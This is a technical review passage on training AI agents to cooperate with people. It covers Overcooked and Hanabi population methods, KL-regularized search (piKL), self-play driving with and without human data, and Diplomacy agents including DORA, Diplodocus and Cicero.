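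The different random starts are meant to produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier copies are meant to add partners with different levels of skill. Since the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. It also has a memory, so it can watch which way its partner goes round the ring and follow.

Strouse and colleagues varied the set of training partners to test which kind of variety mattered. This table gives the average number of soups delivered per game across the same five kitchen designs.

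| Training partners | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 copies | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained copies only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Including the earlier copies made the largest difference. With them, an agent trained with partners from only four self-play runs scored 8.4 with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 fully trained partners. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 barely changed the score. In these kitchens, an agent apparently gains more from practicing with less skilled partners than from encountering more conventions.

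Strouse and colleagues had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with clone-trained, self-play or population-trained agents (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred it as a partner, although its lead over the clone-trained agent was narrow (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the others, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. It also divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did.

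The clone-trained agent in this trial was a fairly weak example of training with human data. Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and split them between a training partner and a proxy. Their clones scored higher than the earlier ones in three kitchens and lower in two, so the shortage may not have mattered much. But the agent still trained with only one clone. The trial therefore shows that training with a varied population can beat training with a single clone, but not how it would compare with training with a varied population of clones. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

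A varied population can also omit behavior that none of its members has a reason to learn. Every partner in Fictitious Co-Play learned to maximize the same score, but people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that makes both onion and tomato soups. A person who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the same pot, which makes a worthless soup. To address this, the paper proposes training with artificial partners that have hidden preferences.

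### Rewarding differences between partners

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of random starts. Several methods therefore reward partners for being different. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a best response to a population and add a bonus for differences between its members. The bonus generalizes the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $P_i$ is the probability distribution over complete games played by policy $i$, and $\bar P$ is the average of these distributions, the divergence is

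$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, \bar P).$$

The diversity bonus is zero when all $n$ policies produce the same games with the same probabilities. The *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (2021) reports results in Hanabi for Other-Play agents with an unusually high cross-play score of 23.65. Training a best response to a pool of such agents, which were already much alike, gave 23.66. Adding the diversity bonus raised the score to 24.09.

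Any-Play, by Keane Lucas and Ross Allen, gives the training partner a random number at the start of each game and rewards play that lets a separate network guess the number. This way, one partner can learn many styles. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that training with mathematically diverse teammates improved cooperation with unfamiliar AI partners in Hanabi. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) applies a similar reward to simulated household robots and reports a success rate 35% higher than that of earlier methods, which had not produced diverse ways of working together.

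Policies can earn such rewards by differing in ways that a partner has nothing to learn from. When two Hanabi cards are equally useless, for example, one policy may always discard the left one and another the right one. Under Any-Play, a policy could in principle reveal its number through a few harmless moves and otherwise play the same way whatever its number is.

It may seem better to reward incompatibility directly. Given an existing policy $\pi'$, a designer could look for a policy $\pi$ that does well with itself and badly with $\pi'$, by maximizing

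$$J(\pi, \pi) - \lambda J(\pi, \pi').$$

But an agent can satisfy this objective through sabotage. For example, an Overcooked agent could turn on the spot at the start of each game, then cook normally if its partner does the same and block the way to the pot otherwise. It would lose almost nothing when playing with itself and score zero with anyone else, even though it cooks the same way as $\pi'$. A best response to a population of such agents would mostly learn their secret signals, which are useless with people.

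*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls these signals *handshakes* and uses *mixed-play* to prevent them. Some training games begin with a mixture of moves from self-play and from play with the other policy, then continue as self-play. An agent that sabotages the game whenever the opening looks unfamiliar therefore loses points when playing with its own copy. In simulations and in an Overcooked trial with people, mixed-play made agents much more likely to cooperate in good faith.

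*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) uses off-belief learning for the same purpose. As before, training simulates the next moves with imaginary hidden cards, but the simulated partner is either a copy of the agent or the policy it should differ from. Both simulations start from the same observations, so the agent cannot tell from the game so far which partner it has. It can become incompatible with the other policy only by choosing moves that the other policy would misread.

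### Modelling partners and varying the kitchen

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) presents a more recent method, GAMMA, which trains a generative model on games between artificial agents, between people, or both. The model represents each style of play as a short list of numbers, and varying the numbers produces new training partners. In a trial with people, agents trained with these partners scored higher than those trained by earlier methods, and participants rated them more highly.

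Researchers can also use the model to compare populations by placing their styles in the same numerical space. Simulated populations did not always cover the range of human players, which is evidence against relying on simulated variety alone. But the method still depends on varied examples, and in one kitchen it had no clear benefit because the simulated population was poor.

Carroll and colleagues also suggested in 2019 training one agent to work in any kitchen. An agent facing many layouts might need more general ways of coordinating, so self-play might be enough. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tests this idea with a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ Overcooked layouts. A single policy trains by self-play across them, without a population of partners. In cross-play, it did better than population-based training and other methods.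 People also scored higher with it than with population-trained agents, and rated it above leading earlier methods.

This result weakens the claim that an agent must meet varied partners. A rule such as "use the top pot" fails in a kitchen with a different shape, so training on varied layouts favours habits that work more widely, such as getting out of the partner's way. Varying the layout might not remove a convention that doesn't depend on it, such as a code for Hanabi's colours.

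*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) selects training layouts from a set of 6,000 instead of drawing them at random. In tests with a human proxy in five unfamiliar kitchens, selecting layouts by the agents' score worked better than selecting them by the usual measure, *regret*, which is the gap between the agents' score and the best possible one.

### Whether success in Overcooked carries over

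Most evidence that training with varied partners can replace human data comes from Overcooked. The game may be too easy a test because both players can see the kitchen, so a partner's moves don't need to convey hidden facts. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that conventions in Overcooked divide up the work, while those in Hanabi communicate hidden information.

Mistakes are also easier to notice and correct in Overcooked than in Hanabi. If two cooks meet head-on in the ring, they lose a moment and one can turn around. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint may lose a life and still not know which assumption was wrong. Training with unskilled partners was also important to Fictitious Co-Play, which suggests that its agents mostly learned to work around people. That skill would help less with interpreting people's hints.

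The objection limits what the Overcooked trials can show, but they are still relevant because self-play agents failed with people in these kitchens, and the tomato example shows that a partner's intentions can matter even when the whole kitchen is visible. Dizdarević and colleagues have since tested both clone-trained and Fictitious Co-Play agents in Hanabi.

### Learning about a partner from a few games

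An agent with the wrong conventions could still recover if it learned its partner's quickly. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, tested this in two-player Hanabi. They took agents trained by IQL, VDN, Other-Play and off-belief learning, and let each continue learning with a series of fixed partners. They measured *adaptation regret*, the total number of points the pair fell short of a perfect score over $T$ games:

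$$R_T(i,j) = 25\,T - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^{t}\right],$$

where $C_{ij}^{t}$ is the score of learner $i$ with partner $j$ in game $t$. A pair that averages 15 points over 1,000 games has a regret of 10,000.

All the agents needed millions of games to adapt well to partners trained in other ways, whereas Bard and colleagues had proposed letting a newcomer watch ten games. Off-belief learning does well in cross-play with other agents trained the same way, but it started poorly with IQL and VDN partners. With the most varied set of partners, it started level with plain IQL, was behind after 20,000 games, and moved ahead only after about 200,000. IQL and VDN also adapted better without Other-Play than with it.

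Nekoei and colleagues were not surprised, because none of the agents had been trained to learn quickly. Their test measures how fast ordinary reinforcement learning can retrain a network. Fictitious Co-Play agents can also use memory to adjust during a game, which the test does not measure. Running fewer games in parallel and adjusting the learning rate sped up adaptation, but even the tuned agents needed thousands of games to adapt.

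An agent can adapt much faster if it only has to choose among strategies it already knows. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) builds a collection of agents by keeping the best one found for each combination of behavioural traits. Its player estimates its partner's traits and picks a suitable response. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the partner is using each known strategy after every move the partner makes. Nekoei and colleagues note that this works well only if the collection contains a strategy similar to the partner's.

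## Planning held close to human play

Records of human games can also guide an agent while it is playing. The agent searches for better moves than people usually make, but the search penalizes unusual moves, so the agent departs from human habits only when the gain is large enough. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea, in a method called piKL, to chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy.

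Cloning alone tends to produce weak players in games that reward calculation. The Maia chess programs are clones, each trained on about ten million online games between players of similar rating. The weakest Maia programs play better than the people they imitate, because averaging over many players removes individual mistakes. But the strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, seems to play below that level except in very fast games, where people have little time to think. Strong players look several moves ahead, and a network that predicts their moves without looking ahead has trouble reproducing them.

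Unrestricted search has the opposite fault because it treats even tiny differences in value as decisive, whereas people often choose between nearly equal moves by habit. Jacob and colleagues found that two Diplomacy agents trained by self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of the orders people gave. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues found in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that even an agent that starts as a clone of human players gradually drifts away from human play during further self-play.

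### The price of an unusual move

Let $Q(a)$ be the expected score after move $a$, and $\tau(a)$ the probability that the anchor policy, here a clone, gives to that move. piKL chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau).$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner is penalized for departing from the anchor. At $\lambda = 0$ the planner takes the best move, and as $\lambda$ grows, its policy approaches the clone's.

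If the values $Q(a)$ are fixed, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $Q(a) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tau(a)} + \lambda \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\tau$ and leaves

$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$, which makes it zero.

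Suppose people make one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move is worth 1 point while the usual one is worth 0. At $\lambda = 1$, the rarer move has a weight of $0.1 \times e \approx 0.27$, compared with 0.9 for the usual move, so its probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.23. At $\lambda = 0.2$, its weight is $0.1 \times e^5 \approx 14.8$ and its probability is about 0.94.

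Now suppose the rarer move is worth just 0.01 points more than the usual one. At $\lambda = 0.2$ its probability rises from 0.10 to only about 0.105, but unrestricted search would choose it every time. The penalty therefore preserves human habits mainly when the moves differ little in value. A move the anchor never makes keeps a probability of zero however good it is.

If the anchor treats all moves alike, the formula becomes the one that off-belief learning uses, with $\lambda$ as the temperature.

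### When every player adjusts

In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what six other players order at the same moment, so $Q(a)$ is not fixed. Jacob and colleagues handle this with piKL-Hedge, which simulates all the players adjusting to each other over many rounds:

1. Each player draws a move from its current policy.
2. Each player works out what every one of its own moves would have earned against the moves the others drew, and updates the average for each move, $Q^t(a)$.
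3. Each player forms a new policy from these averages and its anchor:

$$\pi^{t+1}(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^t(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_t + \lambda}\right).$$

The temperature $\kappa_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the rule approaches the solution for fixed values. The planner's final policy is the average over all rounds. To keep the calculation manageable in Diplomacy, the planner considers at most 30 likely moves per player and looks one turn ahead, then uses a network trained on human games to estimate each player's prospects.

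The method is a *no-regret* algorithm. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned, after penalties, by using the best single policy in every round. Jacob and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies therefore come close to a Nash equilibrium, with an error that depends on $\lambda$. In seven-player Diplomacy, the method guarantees only that no simulated player could have gained by committing to one policy throughout, and real players may still behave differently.

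Another theorem shows that the planner's long-run KL divergence from its anchor is at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the rewards. This limit is very loose in practice. If scores lie between 0 and 1, as they do under a common scoring system for Diplomacy, then $\lambda = 0.1$ allows a divergence of 10. A policy that always made a move people make once in 22,000 times would satisfy it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether piKL plays like people.

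### Predicting human moves

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. Search guided by a clone approximately solves a similar problem, with the two policies in the KL divergence swapped. They varied how strongly the clone influenced the search and counted how often the program's top move matched the human player's.

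| Players to predict | Clone alone (%) | Best setting with search (%) | Search with the weakest influence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Search improved the prediction of human moves only slightly, but it made the programs much stronger. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of its games against the clone without search and still predicted human moves better than the clone did. In chess, prediction improved most for the highest-rated players, which fits the idea that they plan more. Neither game requires cooperation, so these results only cover imitation and strength.

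In no-press Diplomacy, search did not clearly improve prediction of human orders. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL-Hedge predicted them about as well as the clone did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing with six copies of the clone. At $\lambda = 0.001$, piKL-Hedge was stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty.

Jacob and colleagues also filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents. piKL-Hedge averaged 32.9% of the available score, compared with 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9% for the clone. Most of the gain over the clone evidently comes from search. The penalty adds 1.6 points, only modestly more than the uncertainty in the comparison, but it makes the agent more human-like with no apparent loss of strength.

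### Several kinds of player at once

A single $\lambda$ describes a population in which everyone departs from habit equally readily. Suppose the anchor makes two moves equally often, but one is worth 2 points less. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the worse move has a probability of about 0.00005, so a planner using that value would practically rule it out. At $\lambda = 1$, the probability is 0.12. If half the players have each value of $\lambda$, the average probability is about 0.06, and a planner should allow for the worse move.

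Bakhtin and colleagues therefore draw $\lambda$ from a probability distribution in each round, a method they call DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". In their Diplomacy agents, the simulated players usually have a $\lambda$ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, with equal probability. The agent plays the policy for $\lambda = 0.0001$. It models many of the other players as keeping close to human habits, but chooses its own moves mostly for their value. On the first turn it uses higher values of $\lambda$, which make its openings more varied and human-like.

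RL-DiL-piKL extends this from planning a single turn to training. It uses a *proposal network*, which suggests plausible moves, and a *value network*, which estimates the players' prospects, and repeats a cycle of self-play:

1. On each turn, the proposal network suggests moves for all seven players, and DiL-piKL computes policies for them, with the same human clone as the anchor throughout training.
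2. The players move, and the value network learns to predict the expected result of such play.
3. The proposal network learns to suggest the moves that DiL-piKL favoured.

The high-$\lambda$ players model human play, the low-$\lambda$ players learn to respond to it, and both improve together. The value network also learns what a position is worth when the other players continue in a roughly human way but blunder less than a clone would. An agent trained only as a best response to a clone may learn to rely on the clone's blunders.

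In a varied pool of agents, the two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, averaged 29% and 28% of the available score. An agent trained as a best response to a clone averaged 18%, and DORA, trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13%. Diplodocus later did well in a tournament with people. Meta also used a form of piKL in Cicero, its agent for full-press Diplomacy.

### Human-regularized agents in Hanabi

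Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, adapted the approach to two-player Hanabi. They started from a clone trained on about 240,000 games from Board Game Arena. It averaged 19.72 points with its own copy, and their agent, piKL3, builds on it in three steps:

1. *Build a better model of people.* Search anchored to the clone produces 250,000 new games, with typical $\lambda$ values of 1, 2, 5 and 10 for players of different strengths. A network trained to imitate these games averages between 21.81 and 22.66 points with itself, depending on the $\lambda$ it is told to imitate.
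2. *Train a response.* Reinforcement learning trains a best response to this model, with a small bonus for moves that the original clone considers likely. The bonus mostly settles choices between moves of similar value.
3. *Search during play.* A further search, anchored to the trained response, helps avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a plain best response to the clone. In their first trial, 56 volunteers each played one game with one of the two agents and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

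| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56, including 2 newcomers | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The two agents' scores did not differ significantly. Both averaged higher than the human experts did with the same volunteers, but that lead is also uncertain because the standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points.

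In a second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response (p = 0.097), and played perfect games 32% of the time with piKL3 and 23% with the best response (p = 0.058). piKL3 did better on both measures, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Both agents learned from human games, so the trials don't show how either would compare with an agent trained without them. Hu and colleagues also had too few games to test the three steps separately.

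### Objections to the anchor

An anchor reflects the habits of the people whose games it learned from. In the first Hanabi trial, experts scored almost four points more with other experts than with piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share conventions learned in online forums and tend to play on sites other than Board Game Arena. They propose adapting the anchor to each partner over repeated games, but did not build such an agent. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) addresses a related problem by training a driving agent through self-play on a map of the new city. Local drivers may still have habits that the map doesn't record.

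The anchor also contains errors. The usual reply is that the reward corrects the worst of them, because the piKL formula makes an action exponentially less likely as its expected reward falls. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Simulated cars left the road more than 12% of the time when they replayed controls estimated from recorded human driving, but only 2 to 4% of the time when driven by agents anchored to a clone of that driving. The correction was incomplete, however, since more cars left the road when the penalty for departing from the anchor was heavier.

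The designer must also choose $\lambda$. Its scale depends on the game's scoring, so the values from 1 to 10 that worked in Hanabi would be enormous in Diplomacy. Drawing $\lambda$ from a distribution makes the model less dependent on one number, but the designer still has to choose the distribution and the value the agent plays with. In chess, several settings beat the clone, which suggests that the choice need not be exact, but the best setting varied with the players' strength.

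Finally, there may not be enough data, which Hu and colleagues call their method's main limitation. Few activities have 240,000 recorded games, and a clone trained on very little data may be a poor guide to human play. The best evidence on how much data is needed comes from driving.

### Driving with and without human data

Traffic is a mixed-motive game because drivers have their own destinations but all want to avoid collisions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained agents by self-play in 200 simulated traffic scenes, rewarding them only for reaching their destinations. For some agents, they added a penalty for departing from a clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty was the KL divergence with the clone first, the opposite order from piKL-Hedge.

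They then tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. Without the anchor, agents collided with something in 8.94% of cases when copies of themselves drove all the cars, and in 27.30% when every other car repeated its recorded human movements. The anchor lowered the first rate to 6.40% and roughly halved the second, to 14.65%. It also raised the share of agents that reached their destination in recorded traffic from 67% to 76%, compared with 44% for the clone alone. Recorded cars cannot brake or swerve in response to the agent, so the test exaggerates some dangers and cannot show whether a real driver would understand what the agent was doing.

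Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving network without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on each map, and the network controlled all of them over 1.6 billion kilometres of training. It then beat the best previous programs on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of these.

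The benchmarks contain less human behaviour than the paper's phrase "amidst human drivers" suggests, so the result is weaker evidence against a human anchor than it seems. Simple rules control the other cars in CARLA. In nuPlan and Waymax, a standard formula sets their speed, although in Waymax they follow the paths of recorded drivers. The paper's figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents is a self-play score, because the same network controlled everyone in that traffic. All the tests took place in simulation.

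Gigaflow also supplies human conventions through its reward, which favours staying centred and aligned in a lane and penalizes running red lights and stop signs and accelerating too sharply. Each simulated driver weights these terms differently, and the other drivers cannot see its weights. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Every agent therefore trains with varied partners, much as in Fictitious Co-Play.

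Other attempts suggest that this variety matters. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that training for $10^{11}$ steps did not by itself prepare self-play agents for rule-driven traffic, even with a more detailed reward, and attributes Gigaflow's robustness to its varied reward weights. But *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used similar ideas on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and fell short of Gigaflow's results. Its agents ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, a natural habit for agents trained with copies of themselves.

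*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of adding a small amount of human data to self-play. The agents trained for about 63 years of simulated driving, with a simple reward for reaching their destination safely. They then drove among recorded road users in 10,000 new scenes.

| Human data for the anchor | At-fault collisions (%) | Driving off the road (%) | Safe arrivals (%) |
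|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. But cars left the road more often, so the share of safe arrivals hardly changed. Ten minutes of data lowered that share. How the agents drove is a stronger argument for the anchor. They kept a greater distance, yielded more at junctions and took an average of 64 time steps instead of 38. With an anchor, 2% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without one.

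The comparison does not refute Gigaflow's approach, because the agents without human data had neither its detailed reward nor its varied drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues object mainly to the labour Gigaflow requires. They count nine individually tuned terms in its reward and argue that collecting an hour of human driving is easier. Eugene Vinitsky worked on both projects and on the 2024 study, so the two approaches are less like rivals than they may appear.

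Human data is easier to replace in driving than in Hanabi. Like the cooks in Overcooked, drivers can see most of what matters and can often correct a misunderstanding, for example by braking. Keeping a safe distance works with almost any partner. Many driving conventions are also written down as traffic laws or painted on the road, so a designer can put them into the map and the reward. Hanabi's rules don't include its players' conventions, so a designer who wanted to reward agents for using a particular hint to mean "play your newest card" would first have to know that people use it that way.

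## Whether strong play among people in Diplomacy requires human data

In Diplomacy, an agent that misjudges human conventions can lose allies and strengthen its rivals. The Meta researchers who built the best-known Diplomacy agents concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for strong play among people, and turned to records of human games. Their experiments show that these records help a great deal, but it is harder to show that a strong player needs them.

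### Several stable ways to play

Suppose France and England each have one unit next to a province that a single German unit holds. To take it, one of them has to attack while the other supports. If both attack, they block each other, and if both order support, nobody moves. Say that when the province is taken, the attacker gains 2 and the supporter gains 1 because Germany is weaker. Otherwise, neither gains anything. "France attacks and England supports" is stable, since either player would lose by changing orders alone. The reverse is stable too. But if a France player who follows the first arrangement meets an England player who follows the second, both attack and neither gains anything.

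Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that allies have to agree on which unit attacks, which one supports it and which region to attack. A support order has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly. Seven players face many such choices, including who should ally with whom.

The seven players' scores always add up to the same total, but with more than two players that does not make equilibria interchangeable. Several players can gain together while the others lose, and an agent that doesn't fit into anyone's plans is a likely victim. It could also lose ground by relying on its training partners' habits. For example, if they always left a certain border empty, it might leave its own side undefended against players who attack there.

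### Self-play with two players and with seven

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A Diplomacy player can often combine orders in more than $10^{20}$ ways in a turn, so DORA considers only a short list of combinations for each player. It computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed combinations, plays according to it and trains its networks on the result. To find good combinations missing from the list, it takes a promising one, changes the orders of units around one place on the map, and adds the new version if it does better against the other players' current policies.

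They first tested this method on a two-player variant, France against Austria. Five leading human players, including the top-ranked one on the website webDiplomacy, played 26 official games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. Self-play without human data was therefore enough to beat leading players at this variant, although an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 86% of its games against the version with the most thorough search.

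The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues scored drawn games by squaring each player's number of supply centres and dividing by the sum of all seven squares. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or about 14.3%. In each test, one copy of an agent played with six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games. The "human-started" agent began with networks trained on human games and improved by self-play, but during training it considered only moves suggested by a model that imitates human players.

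| Single agent | With six DipNets (%) | With six SearchBots (%) | With six DORAs (%) | With six human-started agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-started | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

DORA and SearchBot each score below an equal share of 14.3% when a single copy plays among six copies of the other. A difference in strength can't explain this, because the stronger agent should get more than an equal share. Two DORA agents from separate training runs gave the same pattern. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% among six copies of the first. Both runs used the same method and no human data, so they probably settled on different ways of playing.

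DORA's results with DipNet are less clear. It scored more than an equal share against six DipNet clones, which suggests that it can beat weak human-like players despite its unfamiliar habits. However, SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents.

The agent that started from human data also did worse with human-like partners after further self-play. Its score among six SearchBots was 36.3% after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could also change the list of moves considered in training, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. The test partners were all programs built on human clones, so a trial with people was still needed.

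### The Diplodocus tournament

In their later work on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues organised a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The participants knew that one player was a program but not which one, and they received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage them from colluding. Four agents played 50 games each:

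- two versions of Diplodocus, of which "High" trained with a stronger average pull towards the human anchor than "Low";
- BRBot, which trained as an approximate best response to the clone;
- DORA.

Bakhtin and colleagues used Elo ratings to rank the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games. The rating accounts for the opponents' strength and the power each player commanded, since some powers are easier to play.

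| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score (%) | Standard error (points) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27 | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25 | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26 | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23 | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13 | 3 | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The results also do not clearly separate it from BRBot, because Diplodocus-High's four-point lead is less than one standard error of the difference. Its 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, so the tournament supports the claim that an agent trained with human data can do better among people than DORA. Roughly the first 80 games tended to end too early because of a fault in how the contractor ran the tournament.

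DORA's low rank can make its result look worse than it was. DORA scored 13%, and the six people in its games shared the remaining 87%, or about 14.5% each, so it did nearly as well as its average opponent. Self-play without human data therefore produced a mediocre player against these opponents, which is a much milder failure than a Hanabi team scoring almost nothing.

Three expert players reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA made some fairly good offers of support but misjudged what people would do. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack. Another expert saw it start fights it couldn't win without help and fail to cooperate with its neighbours. BRBot instead offered support to nearly everyone. The first expert pointed out that signalling friendship to all the other powers gives them no information.

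All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but disagreed about which version. Two called Diplodocus-Low exceptional or very strong, while the third called it very weak. Each expert saw only seven games per agent, and no two experts saw the same games, so their comments are better evidence of an agent's particular mistakes than of its overall strength.

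### How Cicero works

Cicero plays full-press Diplomacy, so it also has to negotiate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built it from records of 125,261 games on webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversations. On each turn, it works as follows:

1. *It computes an anchor from the conversation.* A network trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the messages so far. If England has just promised to leave the English Channel, the network makes that move more likely.
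2. *It predicts what the others will do.* For each rival, Cicero runs DiL-piKL on itself and that player, using an anchor based on their shared conversation. It therefore takes a promise less seriously when breaking it would benefit the rival. It then draws 1,000 combinations of orders for the other players and reweights them, because rivals may have coordinated in private conversations that Cicero can't see.
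3. *It chooses its own orders.* Cicero picks the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i),$$

   where $u_i$ is its expected result, $\pi_{-i}$ is the predicted play of the others, $\tau_i$ is the anchor and $\lambda = 0.003$.
4. *It turns the plan into intents.* An intent is a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Cicero's part is what it currently plans to do. For the recipient, it selects the orders that would help Cicero most, from among those the recipient is likely to give. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message that fits these orders.
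5. *It filters the message.* A set of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense, and further checks reject messages that contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's prospects.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England refuses, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England demands that Cicero also abandon two important positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

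Cicero uses human-regularised planning in steps 2 and 3, and in the self-play that trained the network for estimating $u_i$. The penalty for departing from human play is small when Cicero chooses its own orders. If the anchor gives one action a probability of 50% and another 1%, the penalty for choosing the rarer one is $0.003 \times \log 50 \approx 0.012$, so Cicero will choose it if it raises the expected score by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses larger values of $\lambda$ when predicting the other players.

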